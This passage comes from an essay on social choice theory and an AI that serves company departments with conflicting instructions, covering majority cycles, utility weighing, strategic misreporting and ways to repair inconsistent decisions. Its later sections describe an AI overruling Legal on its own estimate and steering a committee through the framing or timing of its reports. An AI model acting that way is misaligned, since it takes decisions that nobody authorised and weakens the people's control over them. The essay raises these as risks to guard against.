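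The scale also depends on which options the AI includes. Suppose someone adds the option of rebuilding the product from scratch. Sales rates this at 2 and Security at 8, but Finance thinks rebuilding is worse than delaying by as much as delaying is worse than cutting. On a new scale from 0 to 10, Finance's utilities become 7.5 for ship, 5 for delay, 10 for cut and 0 for rebuild. The totals are then 17.5, 19, 16 and 10, so adding an option that nobody would choose has made delay win.

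Peitler and Schlag defend this kind of dependence because other possibilities can provide useful context. In the case of the five children, those possibilities make it clear how little one more toy matters compared with a life. But a company that accepts this argument has to decide which possibilities to include. If the AI considers only two options at a time and rescales the scores for each pair, every head gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. The totals then match the 2–1 votes, and the cycle returns.

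### Members who exaggerate

An AI that adds up reported utilities gives people a reason to misreport them. If the heads could use any numbers they liked, Sales could claim that shipping was worth 12, and ship would beat cut by 17 to 16. Limiting each number to 10 prevents this, but Sales can still exaggerate its second choice to stop cut, its last choice, from winning. If it claims that a delay is worth 7 instead of 4, delay wins with 17. The other heads can do the same. If all three report 10 for their second choices, every option gets 20, and the AI learns nothing about who cares more.

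Other procedures have similar problems. In a second paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) apply a theorem by Allan Gibbard to AI systems that learn by watching several people. If nobody can gain by acting strategically, the system must limit the outcomes to two, let one person choose from a fixed menu, or pick at random between procedures of these kinds.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined a common way of training AI, in which people compare its outputs, and showed that one strategic person can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. But they also proved that any method immune to such behaviour can do very badly; with three people, it may achieve only a third of the best possible total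 benefit. They proposed using the median of people's estimated preferences, which leaves little to gain from lying if some further assumptions hold. The result approaches the best possible one as the number of people and the amount of data grow, so the method offers less to a committee of three.

Another remedy is for the AI to ignore strength of preference and count only which side each person takes on each question. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) shows that people then can't gain by exaggerating. One such method does worst when a small group with a strong preference faces a majority that hardly cares, like the sick child against the other four. The loss was limited in the paper's data on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and moral dilemmas. But any such remedy gives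 up the information that made weighing attractive, which is how much each person cares.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues suggest discouraging lies by having the AI learn from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. They compared two versions of a vote with three voters and three options. When a vote had no direct effect on the voter, a third of the possible sets of preferences gave the voter an opportunity to gain by misrepresenting them. When the direct effect mattered as much as the collective result, the share fell to a ninth. In a company, the AI could look at what departments buy with their own budgets. If Security pays for outside reviews, it probably values them. But a department with a large budget can make such purchases more easily, so the AI would have to allow for differences in budget.

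### When members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the members agree on how likely each outcome is. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show why this matters with the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects 27, which is 90% of 30. Both prefer the second plan, but Critch and Russell prove that a robot with fixed weights cannot carry it out. An AI that serves people with different beliefs as well as possible has to shift weight over time towards those whose predictions prove more accurate.

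Departments often disagree for this kind of reason. Security may rate shipping at 0 because it expects a breach, while Sales thinks a breach is unlikely. If the company ships and there is no breach, an AI that followed Critch and Russell's rule would give Sales's interests more weight in later disputes. Alice and Bob might agree to this, but a company would hardly want its security to count for less because the head of Security made a bad forecast. The AI would do better to look for evidence about the risk before weighing anyone's interests.

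### Officers who speak for a role

It is also unclear whose interests the figures for Security describe. The head of Security may want a review to protect customers, or to avoid personal blame for a breach. If the AI counts only personal interests, a head who retires next month has almost no stake in a release that could damage the company for years. The Pareto condition then becomes dangerous too, because if all three heads would get larger bonuses by hiding a loss until next year, the sum of their interests favours hiding it.

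*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that where an individual's preferences are a poor guide, an AI should follow standards suited to its task and role. The AI could treat officers similarly, reading Security's figures as a judgement of how well each option protects the company's systems. This is more sensible, but the figures no longer measure any member's interests. The weight on Security becomes a policy judgement about how much safety should matter to the company compared with sales.

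Most people with a personal stake in the release are not on the committee. They include shareholders, other employees and, more broadly, customers. If the AI should serve everyone's interests, it has to estimate these people's interests too, and it should probably give the three heads' own interests very little weight.

### Groups, individuals and cells

The alignment researcher Thomas Cederborg makes a more basic objection in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, which considers powerful AI systems that would do what humanity as a whole wants. Cederborg argues that groups and individuals are completely different kinds of thing. A person has wishes before an AI tries to work them out, and can object if it gets them wrong. A group can want something only once there is a rule for settling its members' disagreements, and the members may disagree about the rule too. Each rule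 defines a different group with different wishes, and there is no group before the rule is chosen that could say which one is right.

Cederborg compares a group's members to a person's cells. If someone wanted to upload their mind to a computer and leave no living cells behind, an AI that helped them would destroy every cell without misunderstanding the person. Similarly, an AI could do exactly what a group wanted and still harm its members.

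In one of Cederborg's examples, an AI adds up everyone's utilities after rescaling them to have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. One person, Bob, gives the highest possible rating to one option and the lowest to all the others. Because Bob's ratings hardly vary, the rescaling magnifies the one exception. With a million options, Bob would outvote nearly 300 people whose ratings were evenly spread. Cederborg imagines far more options than that, enough for Bob to outvote billions. A scale from 0 to 10 would prevent this, since Bob could give no option more than 10, but the example shows how much power a seemingly harmless choice of scale can give one person.

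The best reply is that a company, unlike an arbitrary collection of people, has a charter and members who joined under rules for settling disagreements and for changing those rules. A board can therefore tell an AI that it has misread what the company wants. The AI's powers are also limited, and members who dislike the result can leave. This reply works, but it supports the view that only authorised decisions count, because few company charters require anyone to maximise a weighted sum of the members' interests.

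A defender of weighing could instead agree that there is no group to serve and say that the AI serves each member, using the sum to divide its help among them. Cederborg would object that the members still lack control over their own affairs. In another of the post's examples, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and everyone else wants him to stop liking it, so a sum of their preferences favours changing him. Hard limits like those in Yang and colleagues' model could protect each member's private matters, although Sen's theorem means they may sometimes block an outcome that everyone prefers.

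### From weighing to governing

An AI that estimates the utilities, sets the weights and acts on the total makes the company's decision itself. In the support case, it would overrule Legal on 260 replies a day based on a guess about what Legal objects to. Legal might have a reason the AI doesn't know about, such as a past lawsuit over a password reset.

Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choices such as weights and minimum levels of welfare "concentrate power in whoever sets them". They reply that developers already make such choices without stating them when they decide whose feedback to train a model on, and that people can challenge a weight more easily once they can see it. A company could apply this by having its board approve the weights and the scale in advance. The AI could then report its totals to the committee, along with the changes that would alter the result. A lead of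 16 to 15 that disappears under another reasonable scale is a poor basis for action, and the committee should know this before it cuts the product.

If the board approves the weights, weighing becomes an authorised procedure, which someone who holds the second view can accept. The two views still disagree about what an AI should do when nobody has approved any weights. The case for letting it weigh interests on its own is strongest when conflicts are small, frequent and easy to reverse. If two departments each want their report to run first overnight, and the order makes a difference of ten minutes, waking a manager to decide would be more disruptive than either order. The AI can pick an order, tell both departments what it did, and change it if one objects.

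## How often organisations are inconsistent and what it costs them

An AI that mishandles two departments' overnight reports wastes ten minutes. Whether organisations need more help with inconsistent instructions depends on how often they contradict themselves and how much they lose by it. Pettit thinks a group that habitually contradicted itself could not pursue its purpose. The economist Richard Cyert and the organisation theorist James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that companies contradict themselves all the time and usually get by.

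### The chance of a majority cycle

A person can rank three options in six ways, so three people can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. The release committee's cycle occurs when each of the three heads holds a different one of three particular rankings, which can happen in six ways. A cycle in the opposite direction can also happen in six ways. If all 216 combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. A committee that made one such decision a week would have about three cycles a year.

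The chance of a circle rises with the number of voters, but only to about 8.8%. If the three majority votes were independent, like coin tosses, they would form a circle in two cases out of eight. They are not independent, because only one of the three rankings that put ship above delay also puts delay above cut. Adding options raises the chance more than adding voters does. In simulations with 25 voters, no option beat all the others in 8.4% of cases with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

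The same kind of count applies to the launch committee, where a majority accepted each condition for a launch but a majority also rejected the launch. If each of three members is equally likely to answer yes or no on each condition, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers (9.4%) produce that contradiction.

Real people do not answer at random. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, argues that the only reason to assume all rankings are equally likely is mathematical convenience, and that small departures from this assumption can change the results dramatically. Most departures make cycles rarer, because people in the same group tend to share values or criteria. In a large group, even a weak tendency to do so is enough to make cycles rare. Suppose half the voters rank ship, cut and delay by how much security risk they will accept, and are split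 equally among the four rankings that fit this criterion, while the other half rank at random. Cut then gets 62.5% of the vote against either rival, so a large electorate is almost certain to prefer it to both.

A committee of three benefits much less. If each member has a 50% chance of ranking by risk and otherwise ranks at random, the chance of a cycle falls only from 5.6% to 4.3%. It rises to 21.5% if each head on the release committee instead has a 50% chance of holding the ranking that goes with their job and otherwise ranks at random. The random model therefore overstates the chance of a cycle for electorates but may understate it for committees of specialists.

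### Cycles in elections

Riker, who doubted that the "will of the people" meant anything, looked for cycles in political history. One of his best-known cases is the 1846 votes in the US House of Representatives on the Wilmot Proviso, a proposal to ban slavery in territory taken from Mexico. Riker reconstructed the members' preferences and concluded that the majorities were cyclic. But a roll call shows only how members voted on the questions put to them, so he had to infer the rest of each member's ranking. The political scientist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that they were not cycles. Grofman compares the search for cycles to "hunting for the Loch Ness monster", since reported cycles are few and some are suspect.

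Ballots or surveys that record how each voter ranks the candidates require less guesswork. Scott Feld and Grofman examined 36 elections with ranked ballots. Every election had a candidate who beat each of the others head to head, and in two-thirds of them the majority preferences put all the candidates in a consistent order. Michel Regenwetter and Grofman studied seven elections in which voters ticked every candidate they approved of. In *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* (1998), they reconstructed the rankings that could have produced the ticks and found a consistent majority ranking in six elections.

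Adrian van Deemen's 2014 survey of the literature was less reassuring. It found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, large and small, or 9.4%, and concluded that the practical importance of cycles was still unsettled. The true share is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to write about an election that produced a cycle than one that didn't.

A later study of similar size, Barbaro and Kurella's *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), avoided that bias. They used surveys taken after 253 national elections (212 parliamentary and 41 presidential) in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared the options in pairs. A cycle left only one election without a winner, Peru's 2011 presidential election, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups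 of voters. They also checked all 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, including parties and candidates with no chance of winning, and found cycles in five sets.

Barbaro and Kurella explain this by ideology, since people tended to give lower ratings to parties further from their own position on a left-right scale. This pattern helped prevent a cycle in the Dutch election of 2017, even though two of the majorities among three of the parties had margins of only 8 and 15 people in a sample of 938. A cycle would have arisen most easily if more people had preferred the green party to the conservatives and the conservatives to the centre-left party, but only about 5% of the sample ranked them that way.

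### Cycles in committees

National elections are a poor guide to committees, because committees have few members and often lack a shared scale like left and right. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, analysed 10,354 of its non-political polls. Cycles appeared in 17% of the polls with at least ten votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100.

Dobra (1983), in *Why so much stability?*, collected members' rankings for 32 decisions by small groups. In 28 of them, one option beat all the others. The other four were one full cycle and three near-cycles, in which a tie replaced one of the majorities. However, 24 of the 32 decisions came from one experiment and one university class, and three of the remaining eight had no clear winner. Neither four in 32 nor three in eight is a reliable rate, and Dobra wanted at least ten times as many cases before attempting a rigorous test.

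In one case, an economics department could hire candidate A, candidate B or both. Its 14 voting members preferred hiring both to hiring only B by 9–5, and only B to only A by 8–6, but tied between both and only A. If one particular member had swapped their last two choices, the preferences would have formed a cycle, with each option losing to another. The chair, who had no vote, announced that the department had chosen B, the chair's own favourite, and made B an offer.

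In another case, ten members of a department elected a four-person committee from seven candidates. Their rankings contained a cycle among three candidates, but nobody noticed until the meeting was over, and nobody appeared to have manipulated the vote. An AI with access to the rankings would have detected the cycle at once, but pointing it out might not have helped, since the department had a committee and no one was complaining.

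In 1973, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had ten teams of scientists rank 32 pairs of routes for the two spacecraft later named Voyager. Two of the four methods for combining the rankings put one pair first, and the other two put a different pair first. The laboratory modified one of these pairs and persuaded the teams to accept it. Nobody had to choose between the methods because the options could be changed, which a voting rule cannot do.

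Nearly all the evidence on cycles comes from elections, and most of the rest comes from universities and other non-commercial bodies. Company boards and management teams rarely ask each member for a full ranking, so nobody knows how often their preferences are cyclic. Grofman points out that a vote can also hide a cycle if it stops once it has produced a winner.

### Conflicting goals are more common

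*Content and process* (2023), a review of research on conflict in organisations, describes differences between departments' goals as a permanent feature of companies. Two goals may support each other, but more often a company achieves one at the expense of another. Hu and Bettis (2018) studied carmakers and found that a change meant to improve a car's safety, efficiency or reliability could worsen one of the other two. Obloj and Sengul (2020) found that the more goals a firm pursued at once, the less likely it was to improve on any one of them. This held for market share, costs and exports, but not for revenue or profit margins.

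An AI can sometimes carry out all its instructions even when the goals behind them conflict. Sales may want growth and Finance may want savings in a year when the budget allows both. But the number of possible conflicts grows quickly with the number of instructions. Twenty standing instructions contain 1,140 different sets of three. If only one set in 500 were impossible to carry out together, an AI given all twenty instructions would face about two such conflicts on average. For an AI that serves several departments, a case like the 500 support tickets is therefore probably more common than a majority cycle.

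### A committee that pays to go in a circle

A professor with circular preferences could lose $60 by paying for a series of swaps, and the release committee could lose money in a similar way. Suppose it has decided to ship, and each change of plan costs $10,000 in rework. Security and Finance vote to cut instead of ship. Sales and Security then vote to delay instead of cut, and Sales and Finance vote to ship instead of delay. The committee has returned to its original decision, and the company has spent $30,000.

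The utilities that the three heads had in the weighing example show why each change wins its vote:

| Change of plan | Sales | Security | Finance | Rework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship to cut | −10 | +6 | +5 | $10,000 |
| Cut to delay | +4 | +4 | −10 | $10,000 |
| Delay to ship | +6 | −10 | +5 | $10,000 |
| Whole circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | $30,000 |

Each head gains 10 in total from the two changes they support and loses 10 on the one they oppose. If a general budget covers the rework, the heads break even, and the loss falls on the shareholders and on the staff who had to redo the work. The professor paid for their own mistake, but the committee's members can keep voting sensibly by their own standards without bearing the loss.

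The committee would stop going in circles if its members looked ahead. Finance gains from replacing ship with cut only if cut lasts. If Finance expects the other two to replace cut with delay, which it likes least, it should vote to keep ship. But members may treat each proposal separately, especially if months pass between meetings or a new head joins the committee.

Some of the usual rules against reopening decisions would not help. One common rule allows only members who voted with the winning side to ask the committee to reconsider. Finance helped to choose ship over delay, so it may propose cut. Security then helped to choose cut, so it may propose delay, and Sales helped to choose delay, so it may propose ship. Any two majorities of the same three people share a member, so someone who wants the next change is always eligible to propose it. Requiring a two-thirds majority would not help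 either, because two votes out of three are enough.

A rule that members may not reopen a decision without new evidence would work, because only the proposal under discussion has changed. It would also protect whichever option the committee happened to adopt first. Grofman accepts this bias towards existing arrangements for the sake of stability, and many companies would too, provided that the rule lets them correct a decision that turns out badly.

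Even without such rules, people get tired of arguing. Dobra observes that groups stop "if only because of time constraints", and suggests that members who would like to change a decision also consider how much bargaining it would take. The product may also reach customers, after which the committee can no longer delay it. A committee of people is therefore unlikely to repeat the cycle many times. An AI that carried out each decision within minutes would remove some of these limits, because nobody would have to ask a tired engineering team to start again. The AI could restore them by telling the committee, before each change, how much it had already spent on earlier ones.

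In practice, a cycle is more likely to do harm by making the result depend on something arbitrary, as it did when the department's chair picked candidate B. That matters to the people who lose, but it is hard to express in dollars.

### How companies live with conflicting goals

Cyert and March would not have expected a company's goals to be consistent. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, traces much of the modern economics of organisations to this idea. Cyert and March saw a firm as a coalition of people who have agreed to cooperate without agreeing on its purpose.

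They called the way firms manage this the "quasi-resolution" of conflict. Each department deals with its own problems, so nobody has to compare all the goals at once. Managers work on whichever goal is going worst, then move to another once results are good enough. The firm also keeps slack, meaning staff, money or time beyond what the work requires, which lets it meet demands that would otherwise conflict.

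In a human team handling the 500 tickets, support might ask for 500 replies a day but complain only if fewer than 400 go out. Legal might ask for a person to approve every reply but accept checks on the riskiest 60%. Three reviewers can approve 240 replies a day, which is 60% of 400, so all three heads would be satisfied. After a bad reply gets through, the team might check a larger share for a few weeks and let the queue grow. An AI that took every instruction literally would never find this arrangement. If it reported the contradiction to all three heads, they might feel obliged to defend demands they never meant to enforce in full.

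Inconsistent instructions may also be the terms on which people agreed to work together. Cyert and March thought that managers build coalitions largely by making policy commitments. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over a majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others. In the software company, Legal might have dropped its objections to a launch date in return for the rule on approvals. An AI that asked the company to reconsider the rule would reopen a bargain that isn't written down in any policy document.

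This seriously challenges Pettit's argument, which assumes that the members share a purpose. If they share only a willingness to keep working together, a company may serve them better by partly satisfying each department than by forcing the departments to agree on priorities. The challenge is weaker for commitments to outsiders, because a customer who relied on a promise that a person checks every reply doesn't benefit when Legal and Finance avoid a conflict.

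### Evidence on attending to one goal at a time

Later studies support part of Cyert and March's account. According to *Content and process*, Greve (2008) and Stevens and colleagues (2015) found that organisations respond to poor results on a lower-priority goal only when they are doing well on a higher-priority one. The review also notes that this research is limited because it assumes a firm's priorities are stable and undisputed. The heads of Support, Legal and Finance have not agreed on an order of priority, which is why their instructions conflict.

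Airlines fit the account less well. Replacing aircraft models that have poor safety records is expensive, so safety and profit conflict in the short term. INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* puts the airlines' question as "how safe can we afford to be?" Gaba and Greve (2019) found that unprofitable airlines responded more strongly to a poor safety record than profitable ones did. They would have responded least if airlines attended to safety only once their profits were satisfactory. Gaba and Greve's explanation is that an airline failing on both goals starts to worry about survival, because an accident could put it out of business.

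Peter Madsen studied all the large US commercial airlines operating from 1990 to 2007. Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015) reports that accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when they were well below or well above them. Madsen suggests that managers close to a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. Neither study randomly assigned profits to airlines, so other differences could explain the results. But together they suggest that the danger is greatest when a company is only just meeting its profit target and has no reason to fear for its survival.

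Slack has a similar weakness. It usually builds up in successful firms, so a company may run short of it just when poor results make its departments compete for money. Conflicts that the company had absorbed for years would then surface at the same time.

Some companies gain from pursuing inconsistent aims. Joseph and Wilson (2018) found that Motorola's head office and the division developing a new technology saw it as an opportunity, while an established division saw it as a threat. The two divisions competed for the same customers and internal resources. Motorola separated them, and each then concentrated on its own technology. If Motorola had insisted on one consistent strategy, it might have ended one of the projects before anyone knew which would succeed.

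*Conflict, Chaos, and the Art of Institutional Design* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a computer simulation of firms searching for a good strategy. Disagreement, and changes in who takes part in each decision, can move a firm off a strategy that is better than any similar one but worse than a less similar one. This helps the firm when it judges similar strategies one after another and its internal conflict is not too extreme. The simulation shows that this benefit is possible but does not measure how many real firms get it.

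### When an inconsistency does harm

According to *Exploring safety critical decision making*, accident investigators have repeatedly identified poor handling of conflicting goals as a cause or a contributing factor. Safety may conflict with a budget, a schedule or getting the job done. A manager who asks for both safety and speed may leave a ship's crew to decide which to sacrifice. The crew cannot pursue the two goals in turn when a single decision affects both, and they cannot reverse that decision if the ship sinks.

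An inconsistency is therefore most dangerous when the company has to act on both instructions at once, can't reverse the result, or imposes the loss on people who never agreed to the compromise. It is more likely to prevent conflict between departments when they will accept less than they ask for and can take turns getting it. By this test, the support team's arrangement is acceptable if the unapproved replies are about password resets, but not if they include medical advice, even if the three heads are content with it.

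An arrangement can also stop working without anyone changing an instruction. If tickets rise from 500 to 900 a day, Support will start to complain when fewer than 720 replies go out. Three reviewers can still approve only 240, which is now a third of the replies Support expects, down from 60%. The heads can then no longer avoid the conflict by being flexible, and the AI that counts the tickets will probably be the first to detect it.

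## Whether an AI can remove an inconsistency without picking the winner

An AI that finds a conflict among a company's instructions might make the smallest change that removes it. This is not necessarily neutral, even though it keeps almost everything the company has decided. The release committee, the launch committee and the support team each have several small repairs available, and different repairs benefit different people.

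### Dropping one vote from the circle

The release committee voted for shipping over delaying, delaying over cutting, and cutting over shipping. An AI can remove the inconsistency by setting aside any one of these votes.

| Vote set aside | Ranking that remains | Head who holds this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cut over ship | Ship, delay, cut | Sales |
| Ship over delay | Delay, cut, ship | Security |
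| Delay over cut | Cut, ship, delay | Finance |

Each repair removes a single vote but makes one head's whole ranking the company's, because each vote had one dissenter, who agreed with the majority in the other two. For example, only Sales opposed ranking cut over ship, so setting that vote aside leaves the company with Sales's ranking.

Setting aside the narrowest majority, as Kemeny's rule in effect does, doesn't help, because all three votes were 2–1.

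A cleverer rule won't help either if it uses only the members' rankings and is anonymous, meaning that it doesn't matter who holds which ranking. Suppose such a rule is also neutral between the options. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) takes this to mean that renaming the options renames the winner in the same way. Suppose the rule picks ship. Now rename ship as delay, delay as cut, and cut as ship. By neutrality, the rule must pick delay. But Sales now has the ranking that Security had, Security has Finance's, and Finance has Sales's. The same three rankings are still there, so by anonymity the rule must still pick ship. The same contradiction arises if it picks delay or cut, so the rule can only declare a tie.

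The AI could draw lots, which would give each head an equal chance. One head's ranking would still take effect, and nobody has authorised the AI to settle a product release by chance.

### Four ways to repair the launch decision

The launch committee found that the product was ready and in demand, but voted against launching it. Its problem has the same structure as the release committee's. Grandi shows this by turning rankings into answers to yes-or-no questions. For the release committee, the questions are whether ship is better than delay, delay is better than cut, and ship is better than cut. Sales answers yes to all three, Finance answers yes, no, no, and Security answers no, yes, no. Members A, B and C gave the same answers about readiness, demand and the launch.

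The repairs match too, except that in the launch committee's case the company could also give up its policy of launching whenever both conditions hold.

| What the company gives up | Decision | Member who already held this view |
|---|---|---|
| The vote against launching | Launch | A |
| The finding that there is demand | No launch | B |
| The finding that the product is ready | No launch | C |
| The policy | No launch | None |

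All three members accept the policy, so an AI that went by margins would keep it. The other three votes were 2–1, so again the AI couldn't use the margins to choose among them.

Three of the four repairs prevent a launch, but that doesn't necessarily make not launching the safer reading of what the committee wants, because the number of repairs depends on how the company worded its policy. If the company had split readiness into testing and documentation, another repair would prevent a launch, even though nobody's opinion of the product would have changed.

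The three repairs that prevent a launch also have different consequences. If the AI records that the product isn't ready, the engineers will keep working on it. If it records that there is no demand, the company may cancel the project. If it removes the policy, future committees can reject a product that meets both conditions.

### What counts as a small change

In the support case, Support could give up 260 answers a day, Legal could give up 260 approvals, or Finance could pay for four more reviewers.

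The unit of measurement determines which change is smallest. In percentages, Support and Legal would each lose 52% of what they asked for, while Finance would have to raise its limit by 133%. An AI that compared percentages would therefore leave Finance's limit unchanged. If it counted the customers who would notice a difference, it would ask Finance to raise its limit, because hiring reviewers affects no customers.

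The AI could also spread the burden. With five reviewers, the team could approve 400 replies, send 50 without approval and leave 50 tickets unanswered. A department that had originally asked for more might well get more from this compromise, even though it looks fair.

### Leaving the decision to people

An AI that doesn't want to choose a repair has several alternatives, but each gives it some influence over the result.

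| Response | What the AI can influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report the conflict | Who learns of it, when, and in what words | Managers' attention |
| Return the question to the people who caused the conflict | How they understand the question | A meeting that may end in the same conflict |
| Propose options | Which solutions people consider | They may overlook a better one |
| Hold back irreversible steps | What happens while people decide | Lost time |
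| Choose | The outcome, unless somebody reverses it | An unauthorised decision may stand |

An AI can resolve a circle of preferences by proposing another option. Suppose it suggests a staged release, in which customers get the reduced product now and the full one after a security review. If this is every head's second choice, it beats ship, delay and cut 2–1, because only the head whose favourite it faces votes against it. The circle among the other three options remains but no longer matters. However, a trial with ten trusted customers might also have been everyone's second choice. By choosing which compromise to suggest, the AI would have affected the result, even though the heads were free to reject its suggestion.

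An AI can also draft a statement for people to agree on. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents stand in for lawmakers and each state a position on a bill. An AI mediator writes several summaries of these positions, the agents rate how well each summary represents them, and the mediator uses the ratings to write better summaries. The agents never change their positions or communicate directly with one another.

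This method could help a company find common ground, but it could also produce wording that hides a conflict. All three heads might approve of "releasing promptly once the product is suitably secure". The AI would then have to decide what "suitably" means, and the heads might not realise they still disagreed.

Holding back irreversible steps gives people time to think, but it favours Security and Legal, who would rather wait than take a risk. The AI can reduce this effect by setting a deadline and doing the work that every option requires, such as writing the user manual. A week's wait then costs the company much less than a full security review would.

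Sometimes the AI has to choose because a deadline arrives and nobody has answered. *From Debate to Deliberation* (2026) describes a procedure for groups of AI agents that guarantees a decision, though not necessarily the best one. If the agents have to force a decision, they attach a minority report and a list of conditions for reopening the question. Similarly, if a company's AI ships the product, it could record Security's objection and say that the committee should reconsider if testers find a serious fault.

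### The influence of a report

The wording of an AI's report of a conflict can influence how the conflict is resolved, even though reporting seems to be the most modest response. Suppose the committee chose shipping over delaying in March, delaying over cutting in April, and cutting over shipping in May. The AI could truthfully report that the May vote contradicts the two earlier ones, which would encourage the committee to drop the May vote and ship. It could just as truthfully report that the March vote contradicts the two later ones, which would encourage a delay. The AI would be most accurate if it reported that any two of the votes conflict with the third.

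The AI's timing can also affect the outcome. Schwartz, Spiller and Urbiztondo (1994), in *A Positive Theory of Legislative Intent*, note that the chair of a committee in Congress can block a bill by not passing it on. An AI that mentioned the circular votes only after the company had announced a release date would have a similar effect. If it told Sales a day before the others, Sales could use the time to offer Finance a deal.

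The report also leaves open what happens in the meantime. In *Social Choice and Legitimacy*, the political scientists Patty and Penn discuss *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), in which the US Supreme Court declined to resolve a conflict between standards. Democrats in Pennsylvania argued that the state had redrawn its electoral districts to disadvantage them. The Court agreed unanimously that severe cases of this practice are incompatible with democratic principles. But across this case and one from 1986, judges and litigants had proposed six tests for identifying such cases, and the tests could conflict. The leading opinion concluded that courts couldn't decide these claims. The districts therefore stayed as they were, which is what the people who drew them wanted.

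A temporary arrangement can easily become permanent if it is hard to change. Schwartz and colleagues model this problem for the Supreme Court and Congress. Congress prefers policy *P* and loses *a*|*x* − *P*| when a ruling sets the policy at *x*, where *a* measures how much Congress cares about the issue. Passing a law to reverse the ruling takes time and effort *T*. If a reversal would restore *P*, it is worthwhile only when *a*|*x* − *P*| is greater than *T*. The Court can therefore depart from Congress's wishes by up to *T*/*a* before Congress has reason to overrule it.

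An AI has similar freedom. Suppose it prepares to ship while it waits for an answer, and changing the plan would then cost $10,000. A committee that thought cutting was worth $8,000 more than shipping would still let it ship. The AI shouldn't take the committee's silence as approval, because the members may object but not enough to pay for a change.

An AI can limit its influence by sending everyone involved the same message at the same time and saying in it what it would take to change course.

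### Preferences that cannot form a circle

If the AI returns the question to the release committee and nobody's ranking has changed, the same votes will produce the same cycle. Some political theorists hope that discussion would prevent cycles by making people's rankings single-peaked.

A group's preferences are single-peaked when the options can be arranged on one line so that, for any three of them, no member likes the middle one less than both of the others. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes such rankings as having no valleys.

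To see why such a group can't have a majority cycle, suppose that it has an odd number of members and arrange them along the line by their favourites. Call the middle member's favourite *M*. The middle member and everyone to their right prefer *M* to any option on its left, and together they are a majority. The same argument applies to options on the right, so *M* beats every other option. The group can then remove *M*, find the winner among the remaining options in the same way, and rank that winner second. Repeating this gives a complete ranking.

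No single line fits all three heads' rankings, but for any two heads there is a line that fits both. If the heads agreed on a criterion, one of them would have to change their second and third choices. The criterion determines which head that is and which option wins.

| Criterion | Options in order | Head who changes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security risk, from low to high | Delay, cut, ship | Sales | Cut |
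| Cost, from low to high | Cut, ship, delay | Security | Ship |
| What customers get, from least to most | Cut, delay, ship | Finance | Delay |

The middle option always wins, because each option is one head's favourite. An AI that returned the question under the heading "How much security risk should we accept?" would therefore steer the committee towards cut, while asking how much the company should spend would steer it towards ship. The AI would do better to tell the heads about the circle and let them discuss what matters most. The possible winners are the same as when the AI drops a vote, but now a member has changed their mind, so a real majority supports the result.

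### Evidence from deliberative polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect, using nine deliberative polls from the United States, Britain and Australia. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to discuss an issue for a weekend. Participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups, and question experts and policy makers. Trained moderators avoid steering them towards any option or towards agreement. At the end, participants answer the same interview questions again.

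The polls covered 13 issues, and on each one between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the largest share of participants, and compared this share before and after the discussion. In their simulations with three options, the larger this share was, the more likely one option was to beat all the others.

The share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share tax revenue. The average rise was 13 points across the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention. The share barely changed on the other three, which concerned the British monarchy, Australia's head of state and New Haven's airport.

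Agreement on a favourite option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average, so participants hadn't simply come to prefer the same option. Learning seems to have played a part. On the ten issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less.

The weekend itself also appears to have mattered, not just the reading beforehand. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax revenue. For both halves, most or all of the change in views on tax revenue came during the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

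This is good evidence that discussion can give people's preferences more structure, but the study includes no case in which discussion removed a cycle that left a group without a winner. On all 13 issues, one option beat or tied with each of the others both before and after the discussion, though that option changed on eight of them. So an AI that returns a question to a committee may get a different answer even when the first one was consistent.

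The release committee is also a hard case. Its heads have probably argued about the product for months, so it resembles the three issues that had already received a lot of attention. On those, the share fell by 11 points among participants who knew less at the end and rose by 8 among those who knew more. An AI might therefore help by giving the heads better information before they meet, such as what a review would cost and which faults it would probably find.

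### When discussion makes things worse

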